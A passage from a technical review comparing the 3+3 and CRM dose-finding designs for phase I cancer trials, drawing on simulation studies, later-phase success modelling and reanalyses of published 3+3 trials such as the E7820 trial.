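Hinsley, a statistician at a Cancer Research UK trials unit, suspected that most comparisons favored the CRM because they assumed many dose levels. She simulated 10,000 trials under six scenarios with only three doses, at most 18 patients and a maximum acceptable DLT rate of one third. She ran the CRM with three priors and with groups of two or three patients.

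| Design | Prior | Group size | Correct, average | Correct, lowest and highest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | none | 3 | 45.7% | 29.8% to 63.2% |
| CRM | 1 | 3 | 49.3% | 28.3% to 92.2% |
| CRM | 1 | 2 | 39.1% | 11.9% to 84.2% |
| CRM | 2 | 3 | 36.1% | 9.7% to 81.2% |
| CRM | 2 | 2 | 38.7% | 10.1% to 83.8% |
| CRM | 3 | 3 | 45.8% | 19.9% to 56.0% |
| CRM | 3 | 2 | 41.2% | 20.9% to 62.9% |

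The best of the six versions of the CRM was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the 3+3, one was equally accurate, and the other four were 4 to 10 points less accurate.

With three doses, the 3+3 has few chances to stop too early, which is its usual error. If every dose below the MTD has a DLT rate of 10 percent, the escalation formula implies that 18 percent of trials stop before reaching an MTD with two doses below it, and half stop before reaching one with seven doses below it. The CRM also benefits less from sharing information between doses when there are only three. And 18 patients are enough for a 3+3 trial to treat six at every dose, so the cap on trial size does not restrict it.

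The wide ranges in the last column come from the priors. A prior that favors one dose makes the CRM very accurate when that dose is the MTD and inaccurate when it is not, because eighteen patients provide too little data to overcome a strong prior.

Oron and Hoff isolated this effect by running the same CRM, with the same skeleton and six doses, under three priors. One, a pessimistic prior, gave the highest dose only a 0.2 percent chance of being the MTD. In the scenario where that dose was the MTD, the CRM chose it in none of the trials after 16 patients and in 7 percent after 32. Under a common default prior, which gave that dose a 15 percent chance, the CRM chose it in 35 percent of trials after 16 patients and 41 percent after 32. When the MTD was dose 3, the CRM chose correctly in 73 percent of trials under the pessimistic prior and 66 percent under the default. But averaged over all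 six scenarios, it chose correctly in 47 percent of trials under the pessimistic prior and 54 percent under the default.

Advocates of the CRM reply that a team can choose the prior carefully. O'Quigley and Conaway divide the possible values of the parameter a into one range per dose. If a falls in a dose's range, that dose is the MTD. Giving every range the same weight produces a prior that favors no dose. A team that doubts that the lowest of six doses is the MTD can give its range a weight of 0.05 and each of the others 0.19. Wheeler and colleagues advise teams to simulate their trial beforehand and adjust the settings until the design performs acceptably.

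This would probably have helped Hinsley's weaker versions, but it isn't clear it would have put the CRM far ahead. She concludes that with three doses and uncertain prior guesses, the CRM needs more patients before it becomes the more efficient design. Her results look hard to reconcile with the clear lead Spino and colleagues found for the CRM with four doses and about 12 patients. One extra dose seems too small a change to explain the whole lead, so part of it may have come from a better skeleton, though Spino and colleagues did not report the one they used.

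### How much of the gap comes from unfair comparisons

CRM trials are usually larger than 3+3 trials, which may explain part of the CRM's advantage. By the nonparametric benchmark, the extra patients added 11 to 16 percentage points to the CRM's accuracy on the three curves of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. Without that gain, the CRM would trail the 3+3 by 3 points on the logistic curve and lead by only 9 on the log-logistic curve and 6 on the linear one. Oron and Hoff's results suggest an effect of similar size. Averaged over their six scenarios, the CRM chose the correct dose in 43 percent of trials after 16 patients and in 52 percent after 32.

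So trial size could account for half or more of the CRM's lead in some studies, but not all of it, because the CRM in Spino and colleagues' study sometimes did better with fewer patients. The 3+3's rules also keep its trials small. A team that can recruit 30 patients cannot make the 3+3 use them all to find the dose, whereas a CRM trial can.

Another criticism is that most studies score the 3+3 against a target that doesn't match its rules, which tend to lead to doses with a DLT rate of about 20 percent. Many studies set the target at 25, 30 or 33 percent, and this choice can greatly affect the score. In the earlier five-dose example, the 3+3 finds the MTD in 37 percent of trials when the target is 25 percent. When the target is 33 percent, the MTD becomes dose 4, whose DLT rate of 40 percent is slightly closer to the target than dose 3's 25 percent, and the 3+3 finds it in 15 percent of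 trials.

The CRM still outperforms the 3+3 in the studies that set the target at 20 percent. In the scenarios of Liao and colleagues, the 3+3's average accuracy is only 3 to 5 points higher at that target than at 25 or 30 percent. The objection therefore explains some of the 3+3's very poor scores on particular curves, but only a few points of its average deficit. The objection is also weaker for a team that wants a dose with a 30 percent DLT rate, because the team can set that target in the CRM but not in the 3+3.

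Statisticians who invent a design usually also choose the curves on which they test it. In his doctoral thesis, *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (2008), Oron uses the term "rigging" for the most common form of this, in which the author draws the true DLT rates from the same family of curves that the design assumes. Results at low doses are then exactly as informative about higher doses as the model assumes, which will seldom be true of a real drug. Oron's example is the 1998 paper that introduced escalation with overdose control, a relative of the CRM, and reported that it outperformed many other designs. He also criticizes studies that handicap rival designs by using the wrong method to estimate the MTD from their data, such as taking the last dose given.

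The position of the MTD alone can also create or remove the gap between the designs, as it did in the simulations by North and colleagues. A design's inventor who set the MTD at a high dose in most scenarios would therefore report a large advantage, even if every calculation were correct.

Some inventors now deliberately test their designs on difficult cases. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* tests a new model on eight six-dose curves, including four chosen to be too steep or too shallow for the model to fit well. Randomly generated curves are a stronger safeguard. The CRM of Wages and colleagues still clearly outperformed the 3+3 on such curves, though probably in part because its trials were larger.

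Simulations also assume that everyone follows the protocol, and trial teams often don't. Oron and Hoff describe a CRM trial with 15 doses, reported by Neuenschwander and colleagues, in which the prior favored dose 10. The investigators started at dose 1, and none of the 16 patients treated at the first four doses had a DLT. The team then agreed to skip to dose 7, where both of the next two patients had DLTs. The model still recommended moving up to dose 9. The team put the trial on hold, replaced the model with a two-parameter curve and a stricter rule on toxicity, and treated the remaining patients at dose 6. In a simulation of the original protocol, those patients would have received dose 9. In the prostate cancer trial, the investigators went higher than the model, giving the last group dose 3 when its estimates favored dose 2. The statistician who had advised them could not later recall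 why.

Huson (2012), in *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose*, simulated a milder departure, in which patients in a CRM trial could ask for a higher dose than the one assigned. Fewer patients received less than the MTD, and the chance of identifying the MTD correctly hardly changed. One reason is that the CRM can use a result from any dose, whoever chose it. The 3+3 rules don't cover a group of three in which one patient took a different dose from the other two. But Huson did not simulate patient choice in a 3+3 trial, and clinicians who run such trials also use judgment beyond the written rules. These studies therefore don't show whether departures from protocol narrow or widen the gap between the designs.

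### How much single CRM trials vary

Almost every comparison reports averages over thousands of simulated trials, but a drug developer runs only one. Oron and Hoff examined how much individual CRM trials differ. Their simulated trials had six doses, a target toxicity rate of 0.30 and 32 patients treated in pairs, starting at dose 2. They ran 1,000 trials in each of six scenarios, with a different dose as the MTD in each scenario.

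Oron and Hoff compared the CRM with an up-and-down design, an older kind of counting rule. If neither patient in a pair has a DLT, the next pair gets the next higher dose; otherwise it gets the next lower one. Let p be the true DLT rate at the current dose. The trial is equally likely to go up or down when (1 − p)² = 0.5, which gives p = 0.293, so its doses cluster around a DLT rate of about 29 percent. Unlike the 3+3, this design never stops early and can return to a dose it has left. At the end, the statistician estimates the MTD from the results at all the doses. Oron and Hoff also tested an interval design, which repeats a dose while the observed DLT rate there stays between 0.2 and 0.4.

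The three designs were about equally accurate. Averaged over the six scenarios, the CRM found the MTD in 52 percent of trials and the other two in 54 percent. They differed much more in how many patients each trial treated at the MTD. In the scenario where the MTD was dose 3, the CRM assigned it to an average of about 8.5 of the 15 pairs after the first, but 14 percent of CRM trials assigned it to no more than two pairs, fewer than an equal split among the six doses would have. In another scenario, where the starting dose was the MTD, a fifth of CRM trials moved away from it immediately and never returned to it. Most up-and-down trials treated between three and eight pairs at the MTD, whichever dose it was.

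Any six curves will suit some designs better than others, so Oron and Hoff repeated the test on randomly generated curves. They simulated 2,000 trials with seven doses and 2,000 with four, each treating 25 patients one at a time. The table's counts of patients who received the MTD exclude the first patient. A seven-dose trial had "many DLTs" if more than 9 of the other 24 patients had a DLT, and a four-dose trial if more than 10 did.

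| Doses | Design | Correct | At least half of patients at the MTD | Fewer at the MTD than an equal split would give | Many DLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | CRM | 53.0% | 43.3% | 29.4% | 5.1% |
| | Interval design | 51.4% | 39.9% | 29.4% | 10.3% |
| | Up-and-down | 51.3% | 11.9% | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | CRM | 75.2% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 4.8% |
| | Interval design | 78.0% | 73.1% | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| | Up-and-down | 76.5% | 36.3% | 4.3% | 5.8% |

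With seven doses, the CRM was far more likely than the up-and-down design to treat at least half of its patients at the MTD, but also twice as likely to treat very few there. The interval design, which uses no dose-toxicity curve or prior, varied just as much, so the CRM's model can't be the only cause of the variation.

All three designs were much more accurate with four doses than with seven, and Oron and Hoff recommend at least five or six patients per dose level. Hinsley's trials allowed for six per level, but none of the designs she tested reached 50 percent on average. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Oron and Hoff say their figures are somewhat optimistic because they left out curves on which no dose was close to the target or two doses were about equally good.

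### The order in which patients arrive

By chance, the patients who enroll in a trial may be unusually sensitive or tolerant as a group, or an ordinary group may arrive in an unlucky order. To separate these effects, Oron and Hoff fixed one set of 32 patients for each scenario, with tolerances spread almost evenly over the population's range, and ran 1,000 trials in which only the order of arrival changed. The number of pairs treated at the MTD varied almost as much as it had with newly drawn patients, so most of the variation between CRM trials came from the order of arrival.

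The invented five-dose trial shows how this can happen. Suppose the trial treats patients in pairs, starting at dose 3, which is the MTD and has a true DLT rate of 25 percent. If neither of the first two patients has a DLT, the next pair gets dose 4. If both have DLTs, which happens in one trial in sixteen, the next pair gets dose 2. The CRM then returns to dose 3 only after four pairs in a row have taken dose 2 without a DLT. Even if the true rate at dose 2 is 10 percent, the first four pairs at that dose will all avoid DLTs only 43 percent of the time, and any DLT among them delays the return further. If the same two sensitive patients had arrived near the end of the trial, they would have had much less influence on which doses the others received.

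Oron and Hoff attribute this to the rule that every patient gets the dose that currently looks best. After a few patients, each new result usually changes the estimates too little to move the trial to another dose. The trial then collects more data at its current dose and little about the others. The early estimates that led to that dose are imprecise. After ten patients at a dose with a true toxicity rate of 25 percent, the standard error of the observed rate is still about 14 percentage points.

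A trial can settle on one dose without having found the MTD. Oron and Hoff counted a trial as settled once it had assigned the same dose five times in a row. In every scenario, about half of the CRM trials had settled by the eighth pair and 80 to 90 percent by the twelfth. Trials that settled early were no more likely to be at the MTD than those that settled late, and if anything less likely. This is a reason to be cautious about rules that end a trial once the dose stops changing. Spino and colleagues used such a rule, though their CRM was still more accurate than the 3+3.

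Oron and Hoff still describe the 3+3's accuracy as poor. The correct selection rates in the published comparisons already include the trials that got stuck, so the CRM's average lead over the 3+3 stands. The number of patients treated at the MTD varies less in a 3+3 trial without de-escalation because the trial can never treat more than six patients at a dose. In the earlier five-dose example, 12 percent of such trials treat nobody at the MTD, 51 percent treat three patients there and 37 percent treat six. Oron and Hoff's results do weaken the case for the CRM over counting rules that are better than the 3+3. In their simulations, these rules were as accurate as the CRM, and the up-and-down design was also more predictable. Both men have developed up-and-down methods, so the worry about inventors who test their own designs applies to them too, although their use of random curves reduces it.

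### Replies from the CRM's side

CRM researchers had defended this behavior before Oron and Hoff criticized it. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call the 3+3 "memoryless" because it does not use the results at earlier doses. They argue that designs with memory need fewer patients, reach the MTD sooner and treat a larger share of patients at or near it. O'Quigley and others also see settling as a strength because it suggests the trial needs little more information to identify the MTD. Oron and Hoff's simulations contradict that interpretation, but Oron and Hoff agree that the CRM treats more patients at the MTD on average.

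The variation matters less to a patient deciding whether to enroll than to a company or hospital running a single trial. The patient's chance of receiving the MTD depends on the average across trials, which favors the CRM, while the company or hospital has more reason to care about the chance that its trial goes very badly.

Koopmeiners and Wey (2014), in *The Randomized CRM*, accepted the criticism and tried to fix the method. Whenever the CRM would repeat the last group's dose, their version chooses at random among that dose and its two neighbours, with probabilities proportional to the model's current probability that each is the MTD. The dose therefore changes often early in a trial, when the estimates are uncertain, and less often as evidence for one dose builds up.

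The simulations covered 1,000 trials in each of six scenarios, with six doses, a target DLT rate of 0.30 and up to 45 patients in groups of three. The randomized CRM found the MTD about as often as the ordinary CRM, always within 5 percentage points, and the average number of DLTs per trial differed by less than 0.5. Averaged over the scenarios, randomization reduced the standard deviation of the number of groups treated at the MTD by a third and the mean from 6.7 to 5.9. In four scenarios, it sharply reduced the share of trials that treated at most one group at the MTD. In the other two, where the ordinary CRM already did well, it mostly removed the trials that had treated very many patients at the MTD.

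Randomization also gives up part of the CRM's aim, because some patients get a dose other than the one that looks best so that the trial can learn more about that other dose. Koopmeiners and Wey suggest that a further version could reduce the chance of randomly assigning patients to doses that may be too toxic.

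## Simulations that follow the chosen dose into later trials

Later trials usually take the dose from phase I as given, so an early mistake can determine whether a drug succeeds. If the dose is too low, few patients may respond in phase II, and the company may abandon a drug that would have worked at a higher dose. If the dose is too high, the drug may harm many more patients than it did in phase I and then fail on safety. According to *Looking ahead in early-phase trial design to improve the drug development process* (2023), trialists mostly choose an early-phase design to suit the goals of that one trial, often without estimating the effect on later ones.

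Some statisticians have therefore simulated the whole sequence of trials through phase III, in which investigators randomly assign patients to the new drug or the standard treatment. In *The Impact of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Drug Development Process*, Conaway and Petroni (2019) found that effective drugs succeeded more often when phase I used the CRM or an interval design than when it used the 3+3. In *Overall success rate of a safe and efficacious drug*, Ruppert and Shoben (2018) found the same when toxicity rose gradually with dose, but not when it jumped.

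### Eight toxicity curves followed to phase III

Ruppert and Shoben simulated 4,000 programs for each design and curve. Every drug had five doses, and trials started at the second lowest. The 3+3, with de-escalation, used about 15 patients on average. The CRM and four interval designs, including BOIN and the mTPI, each treated 24 patients in groups of three, with a target DLT rate of 30 percent. The study defined the MTD as the highest dose with a true DLT rate below 33 percent.

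The chosen dose then goes into a phase II trial of up to 37 patients and, if enough of them respond, a phase III trial of 320. In the main scenarios, 20 percent of patients respond at the MTD and median survival is 9 months. Each step down in dose lowers the response rate by 5 percentage points and median survival by one month, until they reach the 5 percent and 6 months expected with standard care. A binomial calculation for phase II and a normal approximation for phase III show how much is lost by choosing too low a dose.

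| Dose taken forward | Response rate | Median survival | Passes phase II | Then passes phase III | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MTD | 20% | 9 months | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| One level lower | 15% | 8 months | 75% | 63% | 48% |
| Two levels lower | 10% | 7 months | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Three levels lower | 5% | 6 months | 9% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

A program that takes the right dose forward still fails about one time in five, because neither later trial is certain to detect the benefit. Choosing a dose one level too low cuts the chance of success by two fifths, and choosing one two levels too low leaves little chance. Ruppert and Shoben assumed that safety concerns would eventually end any program that took a dose above the MTD forward, so they counted these programs as failures.

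The next table compares the 3+3 and the CRM. Success rates marked "about" are estimates calculated from the published dose selections and the chances above. Where Ruppert and Shoben give exact success rates, this method matches them to within one percentage point.

| True DLT rates in percent (MTD in bold) | MTD found: 3+3 / CRM | Dose too high: 3+3 / CRM | Program succeeds: 3+3 / CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
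| 10, 20, **30**, 40, 50 | 23% / 43% | 9% / 31% | about 39% / about 46% |
| 5, 10, 20, **30**, 40 | 21% / 42% | 7% / 30% | about 36% / about 46% |
| 5, 15, 25, **30**, 35 | 14% / 31% | 8% / 29% | about 27% / about 40% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, **20** | 24% / 52% | 0% / 0% | 26% / 52% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, **5** | 89% / 99% | 0% / 0% | 74% / about 80% |
| 20, 20, **20**, 40, 40 | 35% / 40% | 13% / 44% | about 41% / about 38% |
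| 5, 5, **5**, 60, 60 | 90% / 84% | 4% / 17% | 76% / about 68% |
| 20, 20, 10, **10**, 35 | 38% / 29% | 19% / 52% | 36% / about 27% |

On the first three curves, where toxicity rises gradually, the CRM finds the MTD 17 to 21 percentage points more often than the 3+3, but its programs succeed only about 7 to 13 points more often. The gain in success is smaller because a 3+3 program whose dose is one level too low still has an almost even chance of success, while a CRM program whose dose is one level too high has none. This also explains why the CRM has the lowest success rate of the five newer designs on these curves despite being the most accurate, though it is never more than 5 points below the best.

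The CRM's largest gain is on the fourth curve, where every dose has a 20 percent DLT rate and only the highest is fully effective. On this curve, the 3+3 has roughly a three in ten chance of stopping at each dose during escalation. In 11 percent of its trials, it rejected every dose even though all were tolerable.

The 3+3 does best when toxicity jumps from 5 percent at one dose to 60 percent at the next. With de-escalation, a dose with a 60 percent rate passes its six-patient check only 4 percent of the time. The other designs target a 30 percent rate, and 5 and 60 percent are almost equally far from it. If the observed rate is 5 percent at dose 3 and three of six patients have DLTs at dose 4, an interval design selects dose 4, because 50 percent is closer to 30 than 5 is. If a phase III trial then gave dose 4 to 160 people, and nobody lowered the dose or stopped the trial, an average of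 88 more of them would have a DLT than at dose 3, the MTD.

The 3+3's other good results depend more on how Ruppert and Shoben defined success. On the last curve, the CRM usually chose the dose with a 35 percent rate, which is the nearest to its target and would be the MTD under the nearest-rate definition. On the sixth curve, the rates on either side of the jump, 20 and 40 percent, are equally far from 30. Ruppert and Shoben accept that overshooting on the last curve may matter little to a team willing to go slightly above the target, but they do not accept this for overshooting to 60 percent. Their simulated later trials recorded response and survival but not toxicity, whereas investigators in a real phase II trial could notice a high DLT rate and lower the dose instead of abandoning the drug.

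A stricter safety rule removed most of the 3+3's advantage. In the main simulations, the newer designs ruled out a dose once there was a 95 percent probability that its DLT rate exceeded 30 percent. With six patients at a dose, that takes four DLTs, or three if the threshold is lowered to 85 percent. As the rule tightened, the newer designs came to match the 3+3 on the three curves where it had done as well or better, and they kept part of their lead on the other five. Ruppert and Shoben recommend the 3+3 to teams that expect a large jump in toxicity, and a newer design with the 85 percent threshold to teams that do not know the shape of the curve.

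Trial size explains only part of the difference. When Ruppert and Shoben cut the newer designs to 15 patients, about the average for the 3+3, those designs kept some of their advantage on the gradual curves. On the curves with a single upward jump, they fell further behind the 3+3, because 15 patients were too few to show that the higher doses were too toxic.

### Extra patients at the chosen dose

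Investigators can also try to correct a wrong choice before phase II by treating additional patients, called an expansion cohort, at the chosen dose. In *A statistical evaluation of dose expansion cohorts in phase I clinical trials*, Boonstra and colleagues (2015) simulated 3+3 and CRM trials followed by expansion cohorts of 10 to 20 patients. Re-estimating the MTD with the extra data made both designs more likely to identify it. But a CRM trial with the same total number of patients and no separate expansion identified the MTD even more often, and also treated 10 or 15 patients at that dose. They therefore prefer the larger CRM trial where it is feasible.

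Suppose the five-dose trial used earlier to calculate the 3+3's accuracy adds an expansion cohort. Fifteen more patients receive the recommended dose, and the team lowers it if at least five have a DLT. The team would lower the dose 78 percent of the time if the 3+3 had wrongly recommended the one with a 40 percent DLT rate, but also 31 percent of the time if it had correctly recommended the one with a 25 percent rate. Expansion would not correct the 3+3's more common mistake, recommending the dose with a 10 percent rate, because this rule can only lower the dose. In a longer CRM trial, the team would try the next dose after seeing mild results at that one.

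Researchers disagree about how much expansion helps the 3+3. *A Simulated Exploration of Alternatives to Standard Expansion Cohorts*, a 2022 thesis from Vanderbilt University, found that no kind of expansion significantly improved the 3+3's accuracy. The CRM became more accurate when the extra patients were spread over the estimated MTD and the doses next to it, without a substantial increase in DLTs. The two studies may differ on the 3+3 because its rules do not cover the extra data, so the result depends on how the statistician reanalyzes the trial. For the CRM, both studies favor collecting the extra data at more than one dose.

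A liver cancer trial described in *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* shows the risk of committing to one dose too soon. None of the 12 patients in the 3+3 phase had a DLT at any of the three doses, so the investigators declared the highest, 0.75 mg/kg, the MTD and planned to treat 31 more patients at that dose. After two of those patients developed a dangerous shortage of platelets, the investigators lowered the MTD to 0.60 mg/kg. Sixteen patients had started treatment by then, and only four more joined the trial at the new dose.

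*Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials*, a 2026 systematic review, found that only 24.4 percent of trials gave a statistical plan to support adding the extra patients. In *Use of expansion cohorts in phase I trials*, 19 percent of drugs tested with expansion cohorts won approval within five years, compared with 5 percent of other drugs. However, companies have more reason to expand a trial when a drug already looks promising, so this difference is weak evidence that the extra patients improved the choice of dose.

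### When efficacy levels off below the MTD

Conaway and Petroni's results, like Ruppert and Shoben's main scenarios, depend on the assumption that efficacy rises with dose. Boonstra and colleagues rely on it less directly, by treating the MTD as the right dose to find.

Ruppert and Shoben also simulated drugs that do nothing at the two lowest doses and reach their full effect at dose 3. The differences between the designs were much the same as before. In these scenarios, efficacy levels off at the MTD or one or two doses below it, so a 3+3 trial that stops early can still choose a dose that does not work.

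The result changes if efficacy levels off at a lower dose. The table uses the published dose selections for the second curve (DLT rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent) to show the share of trials that choose a fully effective dose no higher than the MTD.

| Lowest fully effective dose | 3+3 | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Dose 4, the MTD | 21% | 42% |
| Dose 3 | 55% | 66% |
| Dose 2 | 83% | 70% |
| Dose 1 | 92% | 70% |

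If the drug reaches its full effect two levels below the MTD, the 3+3 is the better design on this curve, because its usual error of choosing too low a dose no longer reduces efficacy. The CRM's disadvantage comes from the 30 percent of trials in which it chooses dose 5. A team can reduce that risk by giving the CRM a lower target. With a target of 0.25, the newer designs in Ruppert and Shoben's study made recommendations closer to those of the 3+3, but on most curves they still chose the MTD or a dose just below it more often than the 3+3 did.

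For such drugs, many researchers look instead for the optimal biological dose. A review of cancer phase I trials, *Optimal biological dose*, defines this as the lowest safe dose with the highest rate of efficacy. This target suits targeted drugs and immunotherapies, whose severe side effects are rare and often appear only after the first cycle of treatment. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure efficacy or which escalation method finds the dose best.

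In an example published by the consultancy Berry Consultants, Kert Viele shows that even a correctly chosen MTD can be a poor dose to take forward. Viele simulated 1,000 programs for a drug with seven doses, each with a 30-patient mTPI trial, a 30-patient phase II trial and a phase III trial with 93 patients per arm. A program failed if more than 33 percent of patients in either later trial had an adverse event. The last column gives the doses that a 3+3 without de-escalation would recommend, calculated with the escalation formula.

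| Dose | DLT rate | Efficacy rate | Chosen by the mTPI | Succeeds if chosen | Chosen by the 3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2% | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| 3 | 10% | 45% | 11% | 23% | 14% |
| 4 | 15% | 55% | 16% | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 20% | 55% | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| 6 (MTD) | 30% | 55% | 30% | 42% | 16% |
| 7 | 45% | 55% | 15% | 0% | 5% |

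Simulated programs that took the MTD into later trials succeeded half as often as those that took dose 4, although the two doses are equally effective. When the true DLT rate is 30 percent, the observed rate often exceeds the 33 percent limit by chance.

Overall, 44.5 percent of Viele's programs succeeded. With the 3+3's recommendations and the same later trials, about 41 percent would have succeeded. The 3+3 chooses an ineffective dose, or none, much more often than the mTPI, but it also chooses doses 6 and 7 less often, which makes up for most of the loss.

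Changing how the trials used the first 60 patients made a much larger difference. Viele replaced the separate phase I and phase II trials with a single trial that kept escalating the dose in small groups while assigning other patients to lower doses that had already shown some benefit, favoring the doses with the best results. With the same number of patients, 64.6 percent of programs succeeded, and the share that took dose 7 forward fell from 14.6 to 0.5 percent.

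## Evidence from trials that were actually run

In a real trial, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows the true MTD, even after the trial ends, so nobody can calculate how often real trials select it. Investigators would need to treat about 290 patients at a dose to be confident that its true DLT rate lies within 5 percentage points of 25 percent, and a phase I trial treats a few dozen across all its doses.

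Researchers have compared the two designs indirectly. Some have used data from finished 3+3 trials to work out which dose the CRM would have recommended. Others have compared published trials of both designs on how many patients had DLTs, how many received less than the recommended dose, and how long the trials took.

### Twenty-two 3+3 trials reanalysed

Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, applied the CRM and BOIN to data from real 3+3 trials. They drew 60 rule-based cancer trials at random from those published between 2008 and 2014. They excluded 21 that had found no MTD, had no DLTs or did not report them, and five that used a rule other than the 3+3. Of the remaining 34, they excluded ten because the investigators had departed from the 3+3 rules or added a dose partway through, changes that simulations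 usually ignore, and two more because they had fewer than three doses. This left 22 trials.

With a target of 25 percent, the CRM recommended the published MTD in 12 of the 22 trials, the next higher dose in nine and the next lower dose in one. BOIN recommended the published MTD in 14 trials and the next higher dose in eight. The table shows the ten trials in which the CRM's recommendation differed from the published MTD, with the DLTs that occurred during dose escalation.

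| Treatment | Doses tested | Published MTD | DLTs there | CRM's choice | DLTs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ixabepilone | 3 | Dose 2 | 1 of 9 | Dose 3 | 1 of 6 |
| ABT-751 with carboplatin | 4 | Dose 3 | 0 of 5 | Dose 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Irinotecan with UFT | 4 | Dose 3 | 0 of 3 | Dose 4 | 2 of 6 |
| EZN-2208 | 5 | Dose 4 | 0 of 3 | Dose 5 | 2 of 6 |
| E7820 | 6 | Dose 5 | 0 of 4 | Dose 6 | 2 of 6 |
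| Interleukin-2 with interferon | 7 | Dose 6 | 0 of 5 | Dose 7 | 2 of 6 |
| AZD4877 in leukaemia | 7 | Dose 6 | 1 of 6 | Dose 7 | 2 of 4 |
| S-1 with radiotherapy | 8 | Dose 7 | 0 of 3 | Dose 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Brentuximab vedotin | 9 | Dose 7 | 1 of 12 | Dose 8 | 3 of 12 |
| 2-methoxyestradiol | 4 | Dose 3 | 0 of 3 | Dose 2 | 1 of 6 |

In five of these trials, two of six patients had a DLT at the higher dose and none had one at the dose below. The 3+3 permanently rules out a dose after two DLTs, but almost any method with a 25 percent target would choose the higher dose, because its observed rate of 33 percent is closer to the target than zero is. This disagreement follows from how the designs are defined and is not evidence that the CRM was right. The comparison is useful because it shows how often real trials end with data on which the two designs differ.

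The five-dose trial used earlier to calculate the 3+3's accuracy gives some idea of which recommendation is more often correct. Without de-escalation, 35 percent of those trials stop with exactly two DLTs in six patients. Among these, the dose that failed is the true MTD more often (45 percent) than the dose one level down, which the 3+3 recommends (29 percent). However, the dose that failed is above the MTD, and so too toxic, in 33 percent, and below it in 22 percent. These percentages would change with different true toxicity rates.

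In the ixabepilone trial, the CRM's MTD conflicted more with the investigators' choice than with the 3+3 rules. Those rules allow one DLT in six patients, and Silva and colleagues note that the investigators did not use them to choose the MTD in this trial or the ABT-751 trial. The CRM gave a lower MTD only in the 2-methoxyestradiol trial. All three patients at dose 4 had a DLT, which probably raised the fitted toxicity curve at dose 3 too, although no patient at dose 3 had one.

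Disagreement was more common in trials with more doses. The CRM recommended a higher dose in three of the 12 trials with three or four doses, and in six of the ten with five or more. The numbers are small, but simulations show the same pattern. Silva and colleagues conclude that the 3+3 can be about as efficient as the CRM when there are only three doses.

The results depended on the target. At 30 percent, the CRM recommended a higher dose than the published one in 16 of the 22 trials. In nine of those 16, at least half of the patients who took the CRM's dose had a DLT, though no more than six patients took it in any of the nine. In a trial of AZD4877 in solid tumours and lymphomas, only two patients took the CRM's dose, and both had a DLT. The CRM presumably still chose it because 16 patients had no DLTs at lower doses. BOIN, which selects the MTD without assuming a formula for the dose-toxicity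 curve, recommended a higher dose than the published one in only nine trials at this target. Silva and colleagues recommend a 25 percent target for the CRM because it selects overly toxic doses more often at 30 percent. In simulations, Liao and colleagues found a similar risk at 25 and 30 percent.

### The trial of E7820

Mita and colleagues tested E7820, a pill meant to stop tumours from growing new blood vessels, at six doses. None of the 18 patients at the first five doses, four of them at dose 5, had a DLT. At dose 6, two of six patients had one. The investigators stopped and declared dose 5 the MTD. On the same data, the CRM and BOIN both recommend dose 6.

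The six patients at dose 6 are weak evidence for either recommendation. The probability of exactly two DLTs in six patients is 30 percent if the true DLT rate is 25 percent, and 23 percent if it is 50 percent. The result therefore hardly distinguishes an on-target dose from one that causes DLTs in half of patients.

The evidence about dose 5 is better because the investigators later treated 13 more patients there and only one had a DLT, making one in 17 altogether. If the true DLT rate at dose 5 were 25 percent, a count that low would occur only 5 percent of the time. The rate at dose 5 was probably below a 25 percent target, but whether the rate at dose 6 was close to the target or well above it remains unknown. In a CRM trial, more patients would have received dose 6, and their results would have helped to answer that.

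Even if dose 6 was the true MTD, it may not have been the better dose for treating cancer. Brock and colleagues (2021) found that toxicity rises with dose in published dose-finding trials, but found little evidence that efficacy does.

### Running the trials again from the first patient

Silva and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the investigators had used the CRM or BOIN from the start. They simulated each trial 1,000 times with each design. The CRM started at the middle dose, could not skip doses, and assigned patients one at a time or in groups of three. For each simulated patient, they used the outcome of a real patient who had received the assigned dose. When no unused real patients remained at that dose, they drew outcomes at random, with the DLT probability set to either the rate observed at that dose or a smoothed rate that never fell as the dose rose.

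With a target of 25 percent, the designs usually recommended one dose higher than the published MTD in eight trials and the same dose in the other 14. The CRM treated a larger share of patients at the dose it ended up recommending than the original trials had, and in trials with five or more doses it typically needed fewer patients.

About half of the CRM patients' outcomes were simulated, because the CRM assigned more patients to high doses than the 3+3 had treated at those doses. When the CRM treated patients one at a time, the simulated share ranged from 7 to 71 percent across trials and was 56 percent for E7820. The share was about a quarter for BOIN, which started at the lowest dose, as the original trials had.

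The simulated patients could not correct a misleading result among the real ones. In the rerun of the E7820 trial, the simulated patients at dose 6 had DLTs at a rate of about 33 percent because two of the six real patients had. If the true rate was 50 percent, a real CRM trial would probably have seen more DLTs and moved to a lower dose, but the rerun could not reproduce this. Where none of three real patients had a DLT, the simulated patients rarely had one either, although at a true rate of 25 percent, three patients will all avoid DLTs 42 percent of the time. The reruns reuse the counts from the first analysis, so their agreement with it adds little evidence.

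Silva and colleagues' exclusions may also make starting at the middle dose look safer than it is. They excluded every trial that found no MTD, which would include any in which even the lowest dose was too toxic. In nearly all 22 trials that remained, the first DLT occurred at the middle dose or higher, so a CRM trial that started there would have caused little toxicity at first. Investigators giving a drug to people for the first time don't know whether their trial will find an MTD.

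### Patients added after the MTD was chosen

Eight of the 22 trials had an expansion cohort at the published MTD. Silva and colleagues left these patients out because their results had not affected the escalation. For the same reason, the expansion cohorts give a fairer estimate of the DLT rate at that dose. The 3+3 accepts a dose only when few of the patients treated at it have a DLT, so the rate observed during escalation tends to be too low.

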